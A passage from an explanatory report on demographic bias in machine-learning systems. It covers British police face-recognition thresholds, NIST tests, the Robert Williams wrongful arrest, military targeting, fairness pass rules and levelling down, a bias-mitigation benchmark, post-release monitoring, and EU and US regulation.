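The absence of reports is weak evidence in any case. The inspectors found that police do not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. If an officer questions someone because of a false match and then lets them go, the officer may never discover the error, and the person may never find out about the match.

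Soon afterwards, in February 2026, the Guardian reported that police had arrested an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away after an alleged face-recognition error. The Joint Committee on Human Rights cited the report in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), and asked how the Home Office was tracking such arrests and how many there had been. This single case could have resulted from a biased algorithm, an unbiased one that happened to be wrong, or careless policing with either.

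Some of the people exposed to this risk should not be in the database, because police forces have kept photographs they should have deleted. A former biometrics commissioner estimated in 2023 that there were "probably several million" such images, Computer Weekly reported. Deleting them would protect those people from false matches whatever threshold the police use.

### A new algorithm and a new law

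The Home Office expected its replacement algorithm, from the company Idemia, to come into operation in 2026, but now expects police forces to start using it in 2027. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias".

In an earlier, more careful statement, the policing minister told the Joint Committee that police *can* use the algorithm at settings with no statistically significant bias. The committee rightly asked whether police would have to use those settings. The old algorithm had such a setting too. At 0.90 it produced no false matches in any group, but the police chose a lower threshold. "No statistically significant bias" can also mean that the test was too small to detect bias. At 0.85, the old algorithm wrongly returned someone in 12 of every 1,000 searches for absent Black women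 and in none for white women, and the laboratory considered the variation too small to assess as significant.

On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors reported, the government announced plans for a law on police use of the technology. The law would require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and a code of practice for all forces. If a force broke the rules, a new watchdog could ask a court to stop it from using a system. The government intends the law to cover other public bodies too, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

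These plans address several of the failures, particularly the secrecy. But a requirement to test would not have prevented the reversal in 2024, because the police chiefs already had the test results. The law would also need to specify who may change a threshold and on what evidence. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but listed gaps, including who will judge whether a particular use is acceptable and whether the watchdog will have enough money. As of 17 November, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

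### What American tests show

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition and has compared programs from many developers for years. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka examined 189 algorithms. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They tended to be higher for people from West and East Africa and East Asia than for people from Eastern Europe, and higher for women than for men. But some one-to-many programs, which search for a face in a database, showed no detectable difference in false positives.

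Face recognition software has improved, but its false match rates still differ widely between some demographic groups. CaraComp, citing figures from the Federation of American Scientists, reports on the system that performed best in March 2025. Its false match rate for women over 65 from West Africa was 358 times its rate for men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. NIST's continuing tests of one-to-one comparison use the same groupings.

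The American ratio of 358 compares the worst combination of region, sex and age with the best, while the British ratio of 100 compares whole ethnic groups. The larger ratio therefore doesn't mean that the newer system is more dangerous than the British police's old one. A ratio also doesn't show how common errors are. If the best-served group had one false match in 10 million comparisons, a group with 358 times that rate would have about one in 28,000. That rate would be harmless for unlocking a phone but would produce many false leads in a search of millions of faces.

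In both countries' tests, women and people of African descent tended to face more false matches. NIST also found higher rates among the elderly, but in the British test the oldest group, those over about 41, had the lowest rate. Few of the British volunteers were over 65, which may explain part of the difference. As with triage models, each police force therefore has to test the program it uses.

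### From a match to a jail cell

In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. In the New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, Hill (2020) traced how the theft led to the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man who had not been there.

An examiner at the Michigan State Police used a still from the shop's security video to search a database of 49 million photographs. The candidate list included an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. It was ninth on the list, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, which later represented him. The examiner sent the photograph to the Detroit police in a document that described it, in bold capitals, as an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest.

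A detective then put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had seen the thief only in the same video.

In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning, he held the still from the video beside his face to show that they did not match. Prosecutors dropped the case about two weeks later. Williams eventually found a video he had posted from his car, on the way home from work, around the time of the theft.

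The algorithm gave a high score to the wrong man, and people made the errors that followed. The examiner forwarded a weak candidate from a poor picture, and the detective treated the contractor's choice as independent confirmation. It was not independent, because a search program picks out people who look like the person in the video, and a witness who knows only the video will tend to pick the same person. Before arresting Williams, police could have asked him where he had been that evening.

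It is harder to establish whether the algorithm's *bias* contributed. NIST found higher false positive rates for some groups, including Black Americans, so a Black man was probably more likely to be a false candidate than a white man in the same database. But even a program with equal error rates across groups sometimes returns the wrong person, so nobody can tell from one arrest whether bias caused the error.

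Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match in the United States are Black. The algorithm could be the cause, but so could differences in whom police search for, who is in the databases, or how carefully officers check a match when the suspect is Black. To separate these causes, researchers need a sample of complete search records. For each group, they could then count the searches, the false candidates per search, the share of those candidates that officers accepted, and the share that led to an arrest.

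Poor police work on face recognition matches extends beyond Detroit. In the Washington Post investigation *Arrested by AI* (2025), MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. CaraComp has covered a case in which a wrong match put a grandmother in jail for six months.

Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a match, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They must first have other reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. This restores a safeguard for people of every group without changing the algorithm. False candidates will still be more common for some groups, so those groups will still have more contact with detectives looking for that evidence.

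### Military target identification

An army that acts on a false match may kill someone it has misidentified. Armed forces use machine learning to sort video, phone data and other intelligence, and to suggest people or objects to attack. Some also use face recognition. Frenkel (2024) reported in the New York Times article *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* that the Israeli army's program had picked out the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint. Soldiers took him away blindfolded and released him two days later. He said they beat him. Israeli officers told Frenkel that the program sometimes wrongly identified civilians as wanted militants. Her report does not show whether it did so more often for some groups of Palestinians than for others.

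In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), Bruun and Bo of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examine how bias in such systems could lead forces to break the laws of war. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions before attacking. A system that is worse at recognising some civilians makes all three duties harder to meet, because commanders can't count or warn civilians they don't know are present.

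The arithmetic of police searches also applies here, with graver consequences. Suppose a system assesses a million men, of whom 20,000 are combatants, and flags 90 percent of the combatants and 1 percent of the civilians. It would flag 18,000 combatants and 9,800 civilians, so about a third of the people flagged would be civilians. Now suppose 10,000 of the civilians are rescue workers, who carry radios and hurry towards explosions, and the system flags 10 percent of them. It would flag 1,000 rescue workers, instead of the 100 expected from its average error rate for civilians.

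Something like this may have occurred in a real system. For the +972 Magazine article *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) interviewed Israeli intelligence officers about a program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. They said that it sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, because their patterns of communication were similar. They also said that the army had accepted an error rate of about 10 percent, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. If so, the check would have missed almost every wrongly flagged man. The Israeli army denied using a program that identifies terrorists, and said its systems were tools to help analysts, who must examine each target independently. No published test compares the program's error rates between groups of civilians.

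SIPRI's work is legal and conceptual analysis, and there appears to be no public test of any military targeting system that reports error rates by group, as the National Physical Laboratory's test for the police did. Armies have reason to keep such results secret, because an enemy who knows which people a system tends to overlook can imitate them. Armies also often lack ground truth. A force that records the people it kills as combatants, without investigating on the ground, will count its false positives as correct identifications.

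Secrecy does not rule out testing. A laboratory with security clearance could measure false positive rates for rescue workers, farmers who carry tools, or men of fighting age, and a government could publish the rates without revealing how the system works. The British government published its police results by race and sex but kept the threshold secret, and this limited disclosure was enough for outsiders to find the problem.

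## Deciding what to do with a disparity

When a test confirms a gap between groups, someone has to decide whether to use the model anyway, change it or drop it. A hospital, carmaker or police force should set the rule for that decision in advance, as part of the test plan.

### Three pass rules

A gap rule limits the difference between groups. A minimum rule sets the lowest performance allowed for any group. A no-harm rule requires that no group do worse with the model than without it.

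In this invented example, a hospital is choosing between three triage tools. The table shows the share of seriously ill patients that nurses miss without a tool and with each one.

| | Under 80 | 80 or over | Gap rule: at most 2 points | Minimum rule: at most 6% missed | No-harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 2% | 10% | | | |
| Tool X | 8% | 9% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Tool Y | 3% | 6% | Fails | Passes | Fails |
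| Tool Z | 1% | 9% | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Tool X passes the gap rule because it performs badly for everyone. Among 1,000 seriously ill patients of each age group, nurses would miss 170 with Tool X, compared with 120 with no tool, 90 with Tool Y and 100 with Tool Z.

Tool Y looks best by that count, but the count is based on groups of the same size. If nine in ten seriously ill patients are under 80, nurses would miss 33 of every 1,000 seriously ill patients with Tool Y, 28 with no tool and 18 with Tool Z. A minimum rule can therefore protect a small group by putting a larger one at greater risk. The no-harm rule prevents this, but Tool Z passes it even though nurses using that tool still miss 9 percent of the oldest seriously ill patients.

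The hospital could use Tool Z for patients under 80 and Tool Y for the rest. Nurses would then miss 1 percent of cases in the younger group and 6 percent in the older group. This satisfies the minimum and no-harm rules and is better than using any single tool, whatever the mix of ages, but it fails the gap rule because the rates differ by 5 points. For detecting illness, a sensible policy is to require the minimum and no-harm rules together and to treat a large gap as a reason to investigate. Similarly, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, regard equality measures as a useful warning but object when developers use them to choose which model to release.

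*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that designers could combine equality with a baseline for each group, so that nobody can reach equality by making a group worse off. But there may be no model that meets both conditions, as in the table.

### Matching the response to the cause

A hospital can add a check or switch a tool off for some patients within a day. Collecting data and retraining may take months, and they work only if they address the cause of the gap.

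More data from a group helps when the model was trained on too few cases from that group. Developers can estimate the benefit before paying for more data by training the model on a quarter, a half and then all of the group's existing data. If the miss rate for patients over 80 falls from 16 to 12 to 9 percent, more data will probably lower it further. If it stays at 9 percent throughout, the cause is more likely a bad label or a missing measurement.

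Retraining a model on data from the same patients can help if the developer corrects the label, adds an informative input or gives the neglected group more weight. A change that helps one group can make the model worse for another, so testers have to repeat the whole test on new data after retraining.

Changing the threshold is quicker, and it helps when the model ranks a group's patients well but scores them too low. Suppose a tool flags 90 of 100 seriously ill older patients and wrongly flags 100 of the 900 others. Lowering the threshold raises those numbers to 95 and 300. This adds 40 false alarms for each additional seriously ill patient found, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 40 times as bad as a false alarm. No threshold will fix scores that barely distinguish the sick from the healthy.

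Separate thresholds also require the hospital to know each patient's group. Setting thresholds by age is ordinary medical practice, but setting them by race may be unlawful even when the aim is to protect people, so developers need legal advice before they try it.

Withholding the model makes sense for patients who do better without it. A hospital that had only Tool Y could show its scores for patients over 80 and hide them for everyone else. A carmaker can similarly restrict use by condition, for example by disabling automated driving at night. These restrictions make people safer only if the fallback is better than the model.

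Roller and colleagues would rather keep an uneven model in use and give doctors a "package insert" like the one that comes with medicine. It would list the model's performance for each subgroup, describe the training data and warn about groups that were probably underrepresented. They argue that a biased model with clear warnings may still benefit patients, especially where doctors have no other decision support, but that transparency must not replace fairness. Their argument is reasonable for a model that a specialist has time to consult. In a crowded emergency department, a tired nurse may forget the warning, so it is more reliable to have the software hide unreliable scores.

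An extra barrier, such as a second examination for every patient over 80, makes sense when developers can't close a gap soon. It takes staff time on every shift, and hospitals tend to cut such checks at busy times, when the checks matter most.

Abandoning the model is right when no combination of these measures keeps every group within the limit, or when nobody can establish the ground truth well enough to find out. Whatever it chooses, an organisation should record who may undo the decision and on what evidence, since corrections can be short-lived, as was the higher threshold that British police chiefs set for face searches.

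### Levelling down

Developers can close a gap by improving results for the worse-served group or by worsening them for the better-served one. Philosophers call the second method levelling down. Few developers would choose it deliberately, but Mittelstadt and colleagues show that ordinary fairness software often does it automatically.

Their main example is a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer first relabels some borderline Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers, until further relabelling would cause too many false alarms. The software can still close the rest of the gap by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low risk. More white patients then go without follow-up, and no Black patient benefits.

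An invented calculation shows why software prefers this. Suppose 100 people in each group will develop cancer, and the model flags 80 of them in group A and 60 in group B. It flags anyone whose risk is at least 50 percent. The developer can change three sets of decisions:

| Change | Cancers found | False alarms | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 20 people in group B with a 45% risk | +9 | +11 | −2 |
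| Flag 40 more in group B with a 27.5% risk | +11 | +29 | −18 |
| Stop flagging 20 people in group A with a 55% risk | −11 | −9 | −2 |

Flagging all 60 people in group B raises the number of cancers found there to 80, the same as in group A, but results in 20 fewer correct decisions overall. Flagging only the first 20, and no longer flagging 20 people in group A, makes the totals equal at 69 with only 4 fewer correct decisions. Software that maximises accuracy will therefore choose the second option. This finds 138 cancers instead of the original 140, whereas the first would have found 160 but added 40 false alarms.

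A better measure of what is lost by changing a decision would not remove the problem, because changes to cases near the threshold always lose the least, whatever threshold the hospital chooses. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) cites proofs that the best way to equalise selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates is to apply a separate threshold to each group. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) shows mathematically that giving more weight to equality can lower the threshold for the disadvantaged group and raise it for the advantaged one. Giving more weight instead to the result for the worst-off group, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, lowers neither group's acceptance rate.

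Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran the tutorial code for Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on census data about income. They enforced three kinds of equality in turn, and each time the software improved the result for one sex and worsened it for the other. They cite a study of image models by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most of the fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

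Testers often overlook how a repair changes each group's rate because they report only the gap between groups. A gap that falls from 20 points to zero looks the same whether both groups end up at 80 percent or at 69 percent, so a report on any repair should give each group's rate before and after.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose, as an alternative, "minimum rate constraints", which are minimum rates that a model must meet to be chosen. In their census example, they raised the share of women who got a positive prediction to the men's level without lowering the men's share. This reduced accuracy more than the usual method did. They plotted the trade-offs on the training data because results on new data were noisier. The demonstration therefore shows that levelling up is possible, but not how reliably it would carry over to new patients.

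### For and against strict equality

Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, even when reducing it benefits nobody. On this view, a hospital that misses 31 percent of cancers in both groups is better in one respect than a hospital that misses 20 percent in one group and 40 percent in the other. Most egalitarians also value people's welfare, so they can agree that the first hospital is more equal and still prefer the second.

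A more practical argument is that making a model worse for some people could put pressure on a company to fix it. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could lower the model's performance for the better-served group, which often includes the most valuable customers, until the company made the model work for everyone. Benton County in Oregon did something similar in 2004, when it stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. But a developer with the power to lower the model's performance could usually block its release instead, which would apply the same pressure without giving anyone a worse diagnosis.

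Levelling down removes a disparity by making outcomes worse for the better-off group. The objection is that this harms some people and helps no one. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. The closure treated Black and white residents equally by denying the pools to both, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1971. Mittelstadt and colleagues use such cases to argue that equal treatment can still express contempt for the group that asked for it. They conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in machine learning.

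The argument for a no-harm rule is convincing where one person's gain takes nothing from another, but it doesn't apply to a queue. If a triage tool has been putting younger patients ahead of sicker older ones, correcting it will make some younger patients wait longer. That isn't levelling down, because the older patients gain, yet a no-harm rule based on waiting times would forbid it. The same problem would arise in a care-management programme with a fixed number of places, where sicker patients can get in only if healthier ones don't. Where people compete for something scarce, a hospital should ask whether those in equal need get equal priority, and use the no-harm rule only for errors it can reduce for one group without increasing them for another.

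Cancer screening falls somewhere in between. Software can flag one more patient without making anyone else worse off, but the follow-up scan may use an appointment that another patient needed.

### The benchmark of fairness without harm

Retraining methods that promise to reduce bias have multiplied, and Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested 13 of them on seven collections of images. Two of the collections showed skin lesions, and most of the others showed people. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary models, which minimise average error, and tuned them carefully. They then applied this condition to each repaired model *h*:

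average error of *h* in group *a* ≤ average error of the ordinary model in group *a*, for every group *a*

Most of the methods did not reliably beat the tuned ordinary model. This suggests that some earlier studies reported success because they compared a new method with a badly trained baseline.

The exception was RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. It wasn't designed to reduce bias, but by the researchers' count it improved results for both groups in all seven collections. Their averages show that the gap between groups widened in five of the seven, although they describe the result as a gain in equality as well as accuracy. RandAugment therefore passes a no-harm rule but would often fail a gap rule.

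One of the skin-lesion collections shows how far the rules can diverge on real images. Each score below is the percentage of pairs of one malignant and one benign lesion in which the model rated the malignant one as riskier. The groups are younger and older patients.

| Method | All patients | Worse-served age group | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4 | 84.7 | 4.1 |
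| RandAugment | 89.1 | 84.7 | 5.0 |
| Gap penalty | 85.0 | 82.6 | 3.1 |
| Bias mimicking | 89.5 | 86.5 | 3.0 |

The gap penalty penalizes any difference between groups during training. In this medical task, it levelled down: it narrowed the gap by 1 point but left the worse-served group 2 points worse off. Across the seven collections, it harmed both groups in five and helped both in none. Bias mimicking, which resamples the training images to weaken the link between age and diagnosis, improved all three figures on the same task, but it harmed both groups in three of the collections.

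Tan and colleagues also classified each method twice, once on the data they used to choose a model and again on separate test data, and the two classifications did not always match. RandAugment's classification stayed the same in all seven collections, but those of two other methods stayed the same in only two collections each. A developer who checks a repaired model only on the data used to select it may therefore release one that harms both groups.

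Using a bigger model does not reliably reduce a disparity either. The researchers tested three sizes of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The largest had higher average accuracy than the smallest (71 versus 68 percent) but also a wider average gap (7.3 versus 3.9 points). Newer versions of these models now exist, and the benchmark used overall accuracy or ranking scores, whereas a hospital would need miss rates at its own threshold. Its results support trying simple methods first and measuring each group separately.

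### Monitoring after release

A passing result on a bias test applies only to the model version, people and equipment that were tested. A disparity that developers had fixed can return when any of these changes. For example, a hospital may start to receive older patients when a nearby clinic closes, a police force may buy new cameras, or a software company may replace a language model without changing its name.

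Version updates are the easiest changes to handle. The hospital can keep a set of test cases, run each new version on them before it goes live, and stay with the old version if any group's result falls below the minimum. The set needs new cases from time to time, because developers who keep adjusting a model to pass the same test will eventually fit it to that test.

Changes in patients are harder to detect because serious misses are rare. Suppose a tool's miss rate among patients over 80 was 5 percent when the hospital tested it, and the hospital wants to know if it rises to 10 percent. Engineers use a running total for this, called a CUSUM chart. For each seriously ill patient over 80, the hospital makes one of two changes:

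if the tool missed the patient, add ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69

if the tool flagged the patient, subtract ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.05

The total never goes below zero, and the hospital investigates when the total passes 3. If the true rate stays at 5 percent, a false alarm will occur about once every 1,300 patients. If the rate doubles, the chart will take about 110 patients on average to show the increase. A hospital with 20 such patients a month would need five or six months, during which the tool would miss about 11 people. Lowering the limit of 3 would speed up detection but cause more false alarms.

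The hospital should therefore also watch for signs it can measure without a diagnosis, such as a change in the share of each group that the tool flags or in the share of records without an age. These shares can change within days. A change shows that something is different, but not whether anyone is in danger.

Watching every subgroup this way is impractical, because each one needs its own supply of diagnosed cases. *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) proposes searching for the worst-performing one instead. The method measures performance in a few subgroups and fits a statistical model that predicts performance in the others and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then measures the most promising candidate for a new worst subgroup, updates the predictions and repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

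The search found the worst subgroup in census data after about 100 measurements, far fewer than random or exhaustive searching needed. The subgroups were defined by age, race, sex and family relationship. Ha tested the search on stored income and bicycle-rental data that already included the answers. Hospital staff would have to confirm the result on new patients, as with any subgroup search, and search again as conditions changed.

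### European law

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classes emergency triage systems, face searches by police and many AI medical devices as high-risk. *Article 10* of the Act requires the companies that provide these systems to examine their data for "possible biases that are likely to affect the health and safety" of people, and to take appropriate measures against the biases they find. If a system keeps learning after release, the Act also requires its provider to remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will feed back into future inputs.

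None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Use | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage, police face searches and other listed uses | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other regulated products that count as high-risk | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
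| Cars | No direct duty | No direct duty; vehicle law is to adopt similar requirements |

The delay will last longer for some products. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A biased detector could therefore stay on sale unchanged for years, and the rule gives its maker a reason not to improve it.

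The amendment also makes bias testing easier. Companies may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The European Union extended this permission to organisations, such as hospitals, that use high-risk systems, and to makers and users of other AI systems, though it doesn't oblige them to run such tests. They may not pass the data to anyone else and must delete it once they have corrected the bias, if not sooner. These rules protect privacy but make monitoring harder, because a hospital that has deleted its patients' ethnicity data can't easily check a year later whether the gap has returned.

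High-risk systems will also need a monitoring plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance on these plans by September 2027. Roller and colleagues point out that instructions for use must state the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

The Act doesn't specify which groups to compare, which error rate to use, how large a gap is acceptable, or when reporting on subgroups is appropriate. Its duty on feedback covers systems that "continue to learn", but a hospital that retrains its model once a year on its own records could dispute whether the duty applies.

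### American rules

American law has no general duty to test AI for bias. Two sets of federal rules matter most in medicine.

The FDA requires reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective. Most AI devices reach the market by a shorter route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Neither standard sets a minimum performance for each subgroup. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers of AI devices report results by subgroup, but guidance is not binding. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved in advance and then update the model within that plan without a new application. The plan determines whether an update must preserve performance for every group.

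The other rule comes from the Department of Health and Human Services, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It forbids health-care providers that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients. Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule doesn't define "reasonable efforts" or set a limit for any disparity. It also focuses on inputs, so a hospital looking for tools that use race would have missed the care-management score that favoured White patients, which did not use race.

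In October 2025, a federal court struck down the rule's protections for gender identity but left the duty on decision tools in place. Enforcement is less certain because an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about policies that disadvantage a group unintentionally, as most biased models do. The department can also rewrite the rule without Congress, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on it.

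### Technical standards

Standards supply some of the methods that the laws omit. ISO 14971, the main standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes ways to treat unwanted bias in models that classify or predict. ISO/IEC 19795-10 explains how to measure differences between demographic groups in face recognition and other biometric systems. For cars, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough, which would include hazards from a detector that misses children.

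None of these standards sets a maximum gap between groups or a minimum performance for every group. The same limits would make little sense for a cancer screen and a car, but a regulator could set limits for each use. Until one does, a company can follow every standard and still choose how much more often its product may fail one group than another.
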